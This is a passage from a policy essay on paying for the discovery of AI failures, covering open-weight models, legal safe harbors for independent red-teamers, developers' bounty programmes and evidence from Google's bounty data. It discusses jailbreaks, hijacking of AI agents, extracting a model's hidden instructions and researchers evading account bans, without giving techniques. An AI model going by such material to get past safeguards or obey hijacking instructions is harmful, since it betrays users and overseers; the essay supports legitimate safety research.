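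Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. They mention this only briefly, in a paper mainly about energy use. Such a deposit could reward companies for staying silent about failures, since a failure that nobody traces to the model would not delay the refund. A bottle deposit, by contrast, goes to whoever returns the bottle, so the AI equivalent would pay the person who finds the failure, as a bounty does.

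### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models fit this policy badly, because their developers can't monitor conversations with downloaded copies, count usage or withdraw the copies. A developer may also earn nothing from such a model, in which case its share of a revenue-based fee would be zero.

Waste laws usually charge the company that places a product on the market, which may be an importer or retailer rather than the manufacturer. By the same logic, a company that hosts an open model for customers, or builds it into a product, could pay the usage fee. If the pharmacy ran such a model on its own server, it would also take on the developer's monitoring duties. It could change the model, but would probably have to hire someone to do so. Nobody would pay the fee for people who run the model at home.

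The original developer could still test the model, accept reports, publish warnings and release corrected versions, but it could not make anyone install them. Outside searchers, however, would be able to do more with the same budget, because they need no permission to run an open model and nobody can change their copy during a test.

An open model can also remain in use after its developer is gone, much like an orphan product. For long-lived products such as cars, Lindhqvist proposes collecting money in advance, so that it is available even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. But charging a university laboratory in advance for a free model might stop it from publishing the model. It would make more sense to limit advance payments to large developers and use the collective fund to test popular models that nobody maintains.

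### Modified models, small firms and foreign developers

Deployers often modify the models they use, which makes it harder to say who the producer is. For packaging, most countries chose the company that fills the package as the producer because it had the most influence over the design. A Dutch official quoted by Lindhqvist insisted that one party must have final responsibility. American industry groups preferred to share responsibility voluntarily along the whole supply chain, which makes it easier for each company to wait for the others.

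For AI, the developer usually has the most influence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) criticizes developers for routinely using contracts to shift responsibility to deployers, who have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The developer could therefore keep the duty to investigate unless it shows that a deployer's changes caused the failure. The deployer would still have to monitor its own product and hand over the records needed to determine the cause.

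A company that retrains a model extensively should take on more responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The pharmacy's written instructions would fall far below that threshold. But they could still cause a dangerous answer, so computing power is a poor guide to who should investigate a particular failure.

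Fees on confirmed failures would be hardest on small developers. If the three developers in the example had $10 billion in combined revenue, C's $60 million bill would take 6% of its revenue, while A's $10 million bill would take less than 0.2%. Fixed costs would also be a problem, since a company with ten employees can't staff a reporting desk around the clock. A collective scheme could provide one and waive fees below a certain level of usage. It should still require small developers to accept and investigate reports, because a small company's medical chatbot can hurt people too.

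Foreign developers could avoid the fees the same way foreign electronics sellers do. The EU requires many AI providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in Europe, and a government could also collect fees through app stores or cloud companies. Governments of large markets can insist on such measures. Hilton and colleagues expect evasion to do the most harm in small countries and those that import a lot, which describes Kenya's position in AI fairly well.

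Money raised abroad would not necessarily help Kenya either. The OECD notes that when people export used cars or electronics, the recycling fees stay in the country where the products were first sold, and no country has found an effective way to transfer the fees along with the goods. An American or European AI fund might pay mostly for tests in English, French and German, even if patients in Nairobi used the same model. It could instead divide its budget for finding failures according to where people use the models. If 1% of conversations were in Swahili, a $100 million fund would set aside $1 million for them, enough for people to check 200,000 conversations at $5 each.

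## What would a legal safe harbor change for researchers?

A fund could pay Swahili-speaking pharmacists to search for failures, but the developer could still close their accounts halfway through or sue them. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. It differs from a liability shield, which protects developers against damages claims.

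### What independent researchers pay

Independent researchers pay usage fees, often work unpaid, and risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research.

The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator readily reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with the subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, write that such bans quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. A ban can also halt a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account.

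A developer could sue a researcher on several grounds. Breaking the developer's terms of service may be a breach of contract. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, companies can sue and prosecutors can bring charges over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

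| Cost to the researcher | Promise not to sue | Promise not to ban |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Unpaid time | Stays the same | Falls slightly, with fewer interruptions |
| Account bans | Stay possible | Become rarer or shorter |
| Lawsuit by the developer | Removed, if the research qualifies | Stays possible |
| Lawsuit by somebody else | Stays possible | Stays possible |
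| Criminal charges | Stay possible | Stay possible |

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much of a researcher's costs a safe harbor might remove. Suppose a pharmacist spends 100 hours, worth $20 each, on questions about missed doses. Running 5,000 test conversations adds about $8 at the automated rate in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*. A 5% chance of a ban that wastes half the work adds an expected $50, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 lawsuit adds an expected $100. A perfect safe harbor would remove the $150 from the ban and lawsuit risks, or 7% of the $2,158 total.

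A developer is much more likely to flag somebody who spends the same 100 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. If the chance of a ban is 50%, the safe harbor removes $600 of the $2,608 expected cost, or 23%. Safe harbors are therefore likely to help research on misuse more than research on wrong answers to ordinary questions.

These averages understate the fear of a lawsuit. A pharmacist with $10,000 in savings can't pay $100,000 even once, and may reasonably decide not to take the risk. A university can more easily afford the loss, but its lawyers may still tell its researchers not to do the research.

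### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Both would cover research into any flaw, including attempts to produce content the developer's usage policy forbids.

Under the legal commitment, the developer would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that conflict with the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

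Under the technical commitment, which covers account bans, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt the company. It would also let researchers appeal, and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

The main difficulty with a safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their names, institutions, topics and timetables in advance. When the developer's software flags an account, staff would check whether the activity matches a registered project. They could suspend unregistered accounts as usual. Registered researchers could appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within, say, 30 days. Alternatively, trusted universities and nonprofits could approve researchers and take responsibility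 for any misuse.

Registration favours people backed by an institution. Southen, an independent artist, might not have qualified. But the proposal names Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, as one of the organisations developers could trust, so the pharmacists might be able to register through it.

In return for legal protection, researchers would have to test only the systems the developer had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting services or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

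Longpre and colleagues insist that the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This matters most when a finding embarrasses the developer, who then has the most reason to decide that the researcher broke the rules.

A company can give up its own right to sue researchers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. In some countries it is a crime to ask a model for certain images, even as a test. That would have seriously hindered anyone who wanted to check, before the scandal, whether Grok would make sexualised images of children. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments deal with such cases themselves.

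### What companies promised in 2024, and what they promise now

The proposal came with a comparison of seven companies' policies at the start of 2024.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its own discretion | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy only, at its own discretion | No | No |
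| Google | None | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial: allowed attacks on its model if testers reported the results | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI had the broadest safe harbor because it added academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. Its general rules have since become harder to reconcile with that safe harbor. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. Both bans remain in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20.

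The 2026 policies also permit research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but they do so in a passage about training rival models. A pharmacist could reasonably wonder whether asking 5,000 questions about warfarin counts as permitted evaluation or forbidden testing. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, and users can appeal against penalties, but neither helps the pharmacist much in deciding whether to start.

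OpenAI does invite some outside testing through its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, which pays for certain reports (OpenAI, 2026). For example, it covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them. OpenAI may also accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The warfarin error might qualify, but the pharmacist would find out only after doing the work.

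Anthropic's promise is clearer but narrower. In its bounty policy dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for security vulnerabilities in good faith. It generally presumes good faith if they follow its guidelines, but keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide, the same wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. The programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements by a model), which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions separate bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

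There is less recent information about the other large developers. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, which suggests that Google and Meta had not closed their gaps by then. The 2024 comparison left out xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100 for openness, against an average of about 40. That score covers many subjects besides research access, but given how xAI's sister platform X has treated outside researchers, assuming xAI's consent would be unwise.

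Companies that want to offer researchers more protection no longer need to write their own safe harbor. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other firms, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from its terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. The statement covers any "unintended outcome", so it would include wrong medical advice as well as security holes.

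However, HackerOne's text makes no specific promise about account suspensions. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so if the pharmacists tested the chatbot on the pharmacy chain's website, they would need the chain's permission as well as the developer's. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

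### What the law protects

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing for security flaws mainly to make systems safer, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that it also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Stealing data through an AI agent to show that it is possible probably counts as finding a security flaw, but showing that a screening tool favours men may not.

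Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office considers such requests every three years and recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that it is more likely than not to be needed. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) argues for protecting research into bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea.

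In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on AI failures from section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to most of this research. Opening a new account with valid details is not circumvention, and researchers can stay within rate limits by waiting. A jailbreak prompt goes through the model in the same way as any other prompt, so it doesn't legally break a lock.

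The Office also found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. It noted that Southen had finished his project and that other academics had tested jailbreaks on several leading chatbots without trouble. It worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that research outside it was illegal. NTIA, the US agency that advises on these requests, disagreed in part. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention, and it accepted researchers' statements that the law had discouraged them.

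The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all the Office's recommendations on new exemptions, according to the Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Activities in 2024*. Researchers did not get an exemption, but they now have an official opinion that section 1201 is unlikely to apply to them, though a court could disagree.

The exemption might not have helped researchers much anyway. The Hacking Policy Council's wording covered only devices the researcher had lawfully acquired, or systems whose operator had authorised the research. A developer that opposed a test of its hosted model would presumably not have authorised it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that researchers would still have faced claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They asked Congress to include AI platforms in a proposed safe harbor for social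 media research, because several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government required it.

European law is no more reassuring. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no defence for good-faith research. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access that breaches a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages governments not to prosecute security researchers but does not require them to offer any protection. It would be hard to treat asking a chatbot about warfarin as unauthorised access under these laws, but tricking an AI agent into opening private files would carry more legal risk.

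*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI in seven American states. Four of the bills had become law by August. The bills create no liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an AI model. The review is mainly about people who use AI to test other software, such as a specialist a hospital hires to attack its network.

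Disclose.io infers that the bills could still make this work harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to make its model refuse ambiguous requests, even from someone authorised to run the test. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, so developers don't have to include authorised tests among the risks they plan for. But the law doesn't stop developers from treating those tests as misuse.

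### Could a safe harbor do harm?

An attacker caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Klyman and colleagues reply that safe harbors protect only people who follow strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. Their conclusion that safety testing adds no risk is too strong. Promising not to sue researchers leaves every safeguard running, but if a company also promises not to ban them, some accounts will stay open after behaviour that would normally close them. A dishonest researcher, or a thief using an honest researcher's account, would then get more attempts to extract dangerous instructions.

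How much this matters depends on the subject. Extra attempts to get bad advice about warfarin endanger nobody, so a developer could protect that research without asking for much information. For tests involving biological weapons, it could require researchers to register and have an institution take responsibility for them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the need for more evidence on these trade-offs.

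Research can also expose private information, because models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data and agents may have access to people's files. The duty to stop testing and delete such data reduces the harm but relies on the researcher's honesty. The problem rarely arises in most tests, because the researcher sees only their own conversations.

A developer that offers a safe harbor by promising not to sue gives up only its own claims. If a test affects outsiders, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 did, they could still sue the researcher, the developer or both. This protects victims better than a general immunity would, but it leaves careful researchers exposed to claims they may not be able to pay. Those researchers would need insurance or an institution willing to cover them.

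Developers also worry about cost. The Copyright Office pointed out that testing on a company's servers uses expensive computing, which could make it harder to offer free services. Ordinary usage limits address most of this problem. Bad reports are harder to deal with, because each one takes staff time even if the researcher acted in good faith. A developer can require usable evidence as a condition of protection without requiring the researcher to be right. For example, Anthropic's bounty policy requires a working demonstration and lets staff close theoretical reports and false alarms written by AI. Such rules reduce the number of reports but don't provide funding to check the rest.

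### Do free access and credits buy silence?

Many developers prefer to choose their researchers. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications, commissions their work and decides who does what. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. These programmes can provide deeper access and free credits, which a safe harbor can't, but only to the people the company picks.

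Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting access. Other applicants might never hear back. Stanford HAI says this left researchers to either wait for a programme that didn't respond or break the rules and risk losing their accounts.

Credits matter much more to some researchers than to others. They would make almost no difference to the pharmacist, but a university group that needs $40,000 of credits a year to test AI agents has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company that provides them.

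It is hard to tell whether this keeps researchers quiet, because a researcher who softens a paper or avoids a sensitive subject leaves no record of it. Written terms, such as Anthropic's right to veto METR's review, are easier to judge. Anthropic's bounty policy supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to disclose a vulnerability to anyone until Anthropic confirms in writing. The policy itself sets no deadline for this. The 90-day limit in the 2024 proposal would be better, because a company could not delay publication just by failing to reply.

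If an independent body distributed credits, researchers' access to them would depend less on good relations with developers. Developers already donate credits through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing with academics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that its partner organisations could also approve researchers for access. They cite Meta's arrangement with the University of Michigan, which acted as an intermediary for research on social media data. But they warn that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics. A developer could still stop donating after a damaging paper, so a multi-year commitment would be safer.

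### Would researchers find more?

The evidence that legal fear prevents AI research is mostly testimony. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, but the letter does not measure how many projects were abandoned. Longpre and colleagues admit that their discussions left out people whom the risk had already deterred. The Copyright Office's demand for concrete examples was reasonable for a legal decision, but research that never happened is difficult to document.

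A more direct sign comes from a 2023 Ars Technica report, cited by Longpre and colleagues, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from Elon Musk. Musk's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate was a recent example. Researchers probably fear AI developers less, since the known penalties for AI research are mostly bans.

Account bans seem to affect what researchers study. In one academic test of jailbreaks, the threat of suspension limited experiments on Baidu's chatbot Ernie. Longpre and colleagues observed that much outside testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and test them without risking suspension. Bans explain only some of this preference, because researchers also like being able to examine a downloadable model's inner workings. But researchers who test downloaded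 models will not find failures that exist only in a developer's hosted product.

Ordinary software should provide better evidence, because companies have offered safe harbors for security research for years. HackerOne says its 2022 safe harbor is widely adopted, and Cohen says the Justice Department's policy made researchers more comfortable about testing. But HackerOne sells bounty services, and neither adoption nor comfort measures how many more flaws researchers found. Companies also often introduce a safe harbor together with payments and a better reporting channel, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the legal promise.

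OpenAI could provide a cleaner test by comparing the number of serious safety failures that outside academics reported before and after it widened its safe harbor in late January 2024. It could also publish how many researchers' accounts it suspended and later restored, since only OpenAI has those records.

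## How much discovery does a bounty buy?

A bounty is a payment to an outsider for each accepted report of a failure. The best evidence on what bounties achieve comes from Google's programme for ordinary security flaws. Higher rewards there probably bought more of the most valuable discoveries, though each extra discovery cost more than the new average payment. There is much less evidence about bounties for AI model behaviour, and under most current programmes it is unclear whether the warfarin error would qualify for payment.

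### Who pays for a failed search?

Suppose the developer offers a bounty for finding dangerous medical advice, and a Swahili-speaking pharmacist considers spending 100 hours looking for some. At $20 an hour, the search costs $2,000. If the pharmacist has a one-in-four chance of finding an error that the developer accepts, the bounty has to be at least $8,000 to make the search worthwhile.

The developer could instead hire pharmacists for $2,000 each. It would need four, on average, to get one discovery, so it would also spend $8,000. But it would then be paying for the failed searches, which pharmacists pay for themselves under a bounty. A pharmacist who tries four times for the bounty has a 32% chance of finding nothing and losing $8,000.

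With a bounty, the developer doesn't have to check how hard anyone worked. A hired tester might ask a few easy questions and stop, but a bounty hunter who did that would probably earn nothing. But bounty hunters have no reason to report searches that found nothing, whereas if a contractor spends 100 hours on Swahili questions without finding an error, the developer at least learns that somebody looked there. Companies can combine bounties with hired testers. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would test its defences alongside its own teams, in addition to its bounties.

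Bounties favour people who can afford to work unpaid when they find nothing, and failures that are easy to prove. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 bounty hunters what influenced them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was one of the least important. When choosing between programmes, hunters cared most about scope, meaning which systems and flaws a company will pay for, partly because it helps them judge their chances of finding something. Their biggest complaints were about companies that didn't reply or that disputed how serious a finding was. Many of the people surveyed had at least one published report, so the results are less informative about those who tried and gave up.

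A bounty also does little to make the developer care about other people's losses. In the running example, if a bounty let the developer buy searches from the pharmacists at half its own cost, the developer would increase its search from 2.30 units to 3.00, and the chance of failure would fall from 10% to 5%. But the best amount for everyone would be 5.30 units.

### Google raises its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Its rewards had hardly changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The authors all have positions at Google Research. Their data covers 957 distinct security bugs from 487 researchers, an average of about two each over two years.

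The number of bugs rose by 37%, while the average payment per bug rose by 177%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 0.21, so doubling the payment went with about 20% more bugs. The table gives the elasticity for all bugs, for bugs that Google's staff rated high or critical in severity, and for "high merit" reports, which the staff considered exceptionally good. The second and third groups overlap. The last column is calculated from the others.

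| | Bugs a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) | Cost of each extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | $16,800 |

The response was greatest for bugs in Google's most important systems, where a flaw could have global impact. The elasticity for these bugs was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because these bugs are rare. Going by the paper's figures, researchers found about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it.

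The higher rewards had much less effect on reports of severe bugs as a whole, even though these bugs sound just as valuable. Google rates severity by the attack, but the largest reward increases depended on the system under attack, and researchers seem to have focused on the systems where rewards rose most.

After the increase, about as many people submitted their first report each month as before, but a small group of these newcomers were unusually productive. Existing researchers also found more of the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants are professionals who go after the best-paid work, while others come across a bug by chance and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. The nurse who notices the Swahili error is in the second group, so a modest reward and a short form might do more to get the nurse's report than a $100,000 prize would.

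### Did the money cause the increase?

The evidence that higher rewards caused the increase is fairly good for the most valuable bugs and weak for bugs in general. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, allowing for the trends before and after. For bugs in the most important systems, they found a jump of 2.3 a month that was unlikely to be due to chance. For all bugs, the estimated jump was 10 a month, but the interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28.

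The number of bugs found did not rise significantly in two other Google programmes that had not changed their rewards, which makes it less likely that researchers were finding more bugs everywhere. But the average payment in those programmes still rose by 76%. Average payments can evidently change a lot with the mix of bugs, so the elasticities are less reliable than they look.

Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. Cloud bugs had made up about 40% of the main programme's total before the split. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in high-merit bugs and in bugs in the most important systems remained.

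Some of the extra high-value bugs came from researchers moving away from less valuable ones rather than from extra searching. The share of bugs in Google's third-highest tier of systems fell by about half, which implies a drop from roughly ten a month to seven. That may be a good exchange. Wang and colleagues could not rule out effects from changes in rivals' rewards or in the number of bugs waiting to be found. Their analysis stops at the end of 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs spread in 2025, so the prices come from a market that has since changed considerably.

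### The price of one more bug

Before the increase, Google received 1.50 high-merit bugs a month at an average of $5,064, for a monthly cost of about $7,600. Afterwards it received 4.67 a month at an average of $13,017, for a monthly cost of about $60,800. It therefore paid about $53,200 more a month for 3.17 extra bugs, or about $16,800 per extra bug.

That is more than the new average payment because Google also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway. It paid $7,953 more for each of the original 1.50 bugs, and spreading that cost over the 3.17 extra bugs adds about $3,800 to each one. The less researchers respond to a higher reward, the larger this addition. Each extra high-severity bug cost more than twice the new average payment.

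These calculations assume that the higher reward caused the whole increase. If high-merit bugs would have risen to 2.5 a month without it, each extra bug cost about $22,200.

Even at these prices, Google's programme is cheap for a company of its size. At the increased rates, it would pay out about $2.4 million a year. That figure excludes special grants and events, staff wages for checking reports, and the unpaid hours of everyone who found nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of new participants never find a bug that counts, so those unpaid hours may be a large share of the resources that go into finding bugs.

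A company can raise rewards only for the discoveries it most wants rather than paying more for everything, as Google did when it left the rewards for its lowest tier unchanged. Andy Ozment proposed a different solution, an auction in which the reward starts low and rises until somebody reports a flaw. If the developer in the example started at $1,000 and added $1,000 a week, the pharmacist who needs $8,000 would begin searching after seven weeks. The developer would not have to guess the right price in advance. But patients would get the bad advice during those seven weeks, and someone who had already found the error would have a reason to wait for a higher reward before reporting it.

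### Searchers leave for newer programmes

Bounty programmes usually get most of their discoveries soon after they open. When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, researchers found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*).

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. After an initial peak, discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Programmes varied a lot. Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

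Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each bug a researcher finds makes the next find less likely. Later bugs earn higher rewards on average, but not by enough to make up for the lower odds. Suppose each discovery cuts a researcher's chance of another by 20% and raises the reward by 10%. The expected payment for the next bug is then 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the last one, and after five discoveries it is 53% of what it was at the start. The reward would have to rise by 25% each time to keep the expected payment constant. Maillart and colleagues leave out the cost of searching, which would make researchers quit even sooner.

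It is therefore rational for researchers to move to a new programme, where the easy bugs have not yet been found. New people are also valuable to an old programme because they bring different skills and ideas. In the HackerOne data, discoveries rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers.

AI developers may suffer less from this decline, because each new model gives researchers something new to search. But the early rush is best at finding failures that appear in a quick test. Most bounty hunters wouldn't pursue a harm that develops over months of conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because it would take too long to demonstrate.

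### Do outsiders find different bugs?

If outsiders find the same bugs as a company's own staff, a bounty mostly pays for discoveries the company would have made anyway. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared valid reports from insiders and outsiders for two web browsers. Outsiders submitted 48% of the 25,358 reports for Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, and 30% of the 6,066 reports for Firefox.

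Insiders and outsiders found significantly different kinds of bugs in different parts of the software. In Chromium, for example, insiders most often reported programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. Outsiders also submitted more of the reports about critical flaws. A bounty therefore seems to complement an in-house team's work, though the comparison can't show how many of the outsiders' bugs the team would have found later.

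Only 4% to 12% of bugs had a second, independent discoverer, depending on the browser and whether the bug affected the public version or one still in development. Ordinary bug hunting therefore looks more like Varian's total-effort case than his best-shot case, since an extra searcher usually finds something new. The true overlap is probably higher, because nobody can report a bug again after the company has fixed it.

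Repeat discoveries clustered in the first few days after the first report, which suggests that a limited number of bugs are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for a long time. Companies usually don't pay for duplicates, so a researcher who finds an easy bug a day late usually earns nothing.

A low rate of rediscovery also makes a report less valuable in one respect, because attackers may not have found the flaw either. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium bugs and 18 Firefox bugs that attackers had used. These were typically more severe than the bugs outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that bounties could do more to steer people towards the flaws that attackers prefer.

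A hidden security flaw usually does no damage until an attacker finds it, but many AI failures can hurt people without anyone looking for them. Wrong advice about warfarin, for example, can harm the next patient who asks. Reporting the error could therefore prevent harm straight away, even if no other researcher would have found it for years.

### What AI developers will pay for

AI developers pay the most for conventional security flaws. OpenAI's first bounty offered up to $20,000 and excluded safety problems in its models' answers. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI later raised its top security reward to $100,000.

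In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes base payments of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, with more for good reports. OpenAI also introduced loyalty bonuses, which may persuade experienced researchers to stay, and short campaigns for newly launched features, which should have more easy bugs. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, but Google's experience suggests that the total number of discoveries will rise by much less.

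Two other OpenAI programmes cover what its AI systems do:

| OpenAI programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws in OpenAI's software and infrastructure | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| Safety | Hijacked AI agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Independent researchers, who apply |
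| Biology | One prompt that defeats the safeguards against biological misuse | $50,000 | Selected applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

The safety bounty's top reward, reported by SecurityWeek, is about 4% of the top security payment. Researchers can earn it only for severe problems that they can reproduce consistently and suggest a clear fix for. A researcher who can find either kind of flaw would usually earn more by looking for security holes.

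Anthropic also keeps its security bounty separate from its bounties for safety filters. Google launched a dedicated bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, and Wang and colleagues list Microsoft among the other companies with new AI programmes. Even the most generous security rewards can be far below what criminals and governments pay through brokers, but brokers want only a narrow range of flaws and would have no use for the warfarin error.

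### Why is a vague harm hard to price?

A researcher who finds a security hole can usually prove it by using it, for example to open another customer's account. The company can see that this should never happen, estimate what an attacker could do, and check whether a fix worked. Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to assess at each of these steps.

First, the developer and the researcher have to agree that a chatbot's answer is a failure. That is easy when the chatbot tells a patient to double a dose of warfarin, but harder when it gives correct advice and leaves out a warning. Then they have to decide how often the failure must occur to qualify for a bounty. OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents, which requires the attack to succeed at least half the time, would exclude medical errors that are rare but still reach patients every day on a busy service.

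Faults are also hard to count. Paying for each drug the chatbot gets wrong encourages people to split one fault into several reports, but paying only once gives them no reason to find out how far the fault extends. Fixing a fault can also change the model's other behavior. Retraining a model to be more careful about missed doses, for example, might make it refuse harmless questions about other medicines.

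Outside the safety bounty's listed categories, OpenAI considers only flaws with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is a sensible way to avoid paying for complaints that nobody can act on, but a pharmacist can show that an answer is dangerous without knowing how to repair the model.

Uncertainty about acceptance makes the bounty worth less to the searcher. Suppose the pharmacist has a 30% chance of finding a serious error and then a 40% chance that OpenAI accepts it. The chance of payment is 12%, so even the maximum reward of $7,500 is worth only $900 on average, less than half the search's cost of about $2,000. The reward would have to be about $16,700 to cover that cost. If OpenAI promised to accept any error that met a published standard, about $6,700 would be enough, so clearer rules could be worth as much to the searcher as a reward two and a half times higher.

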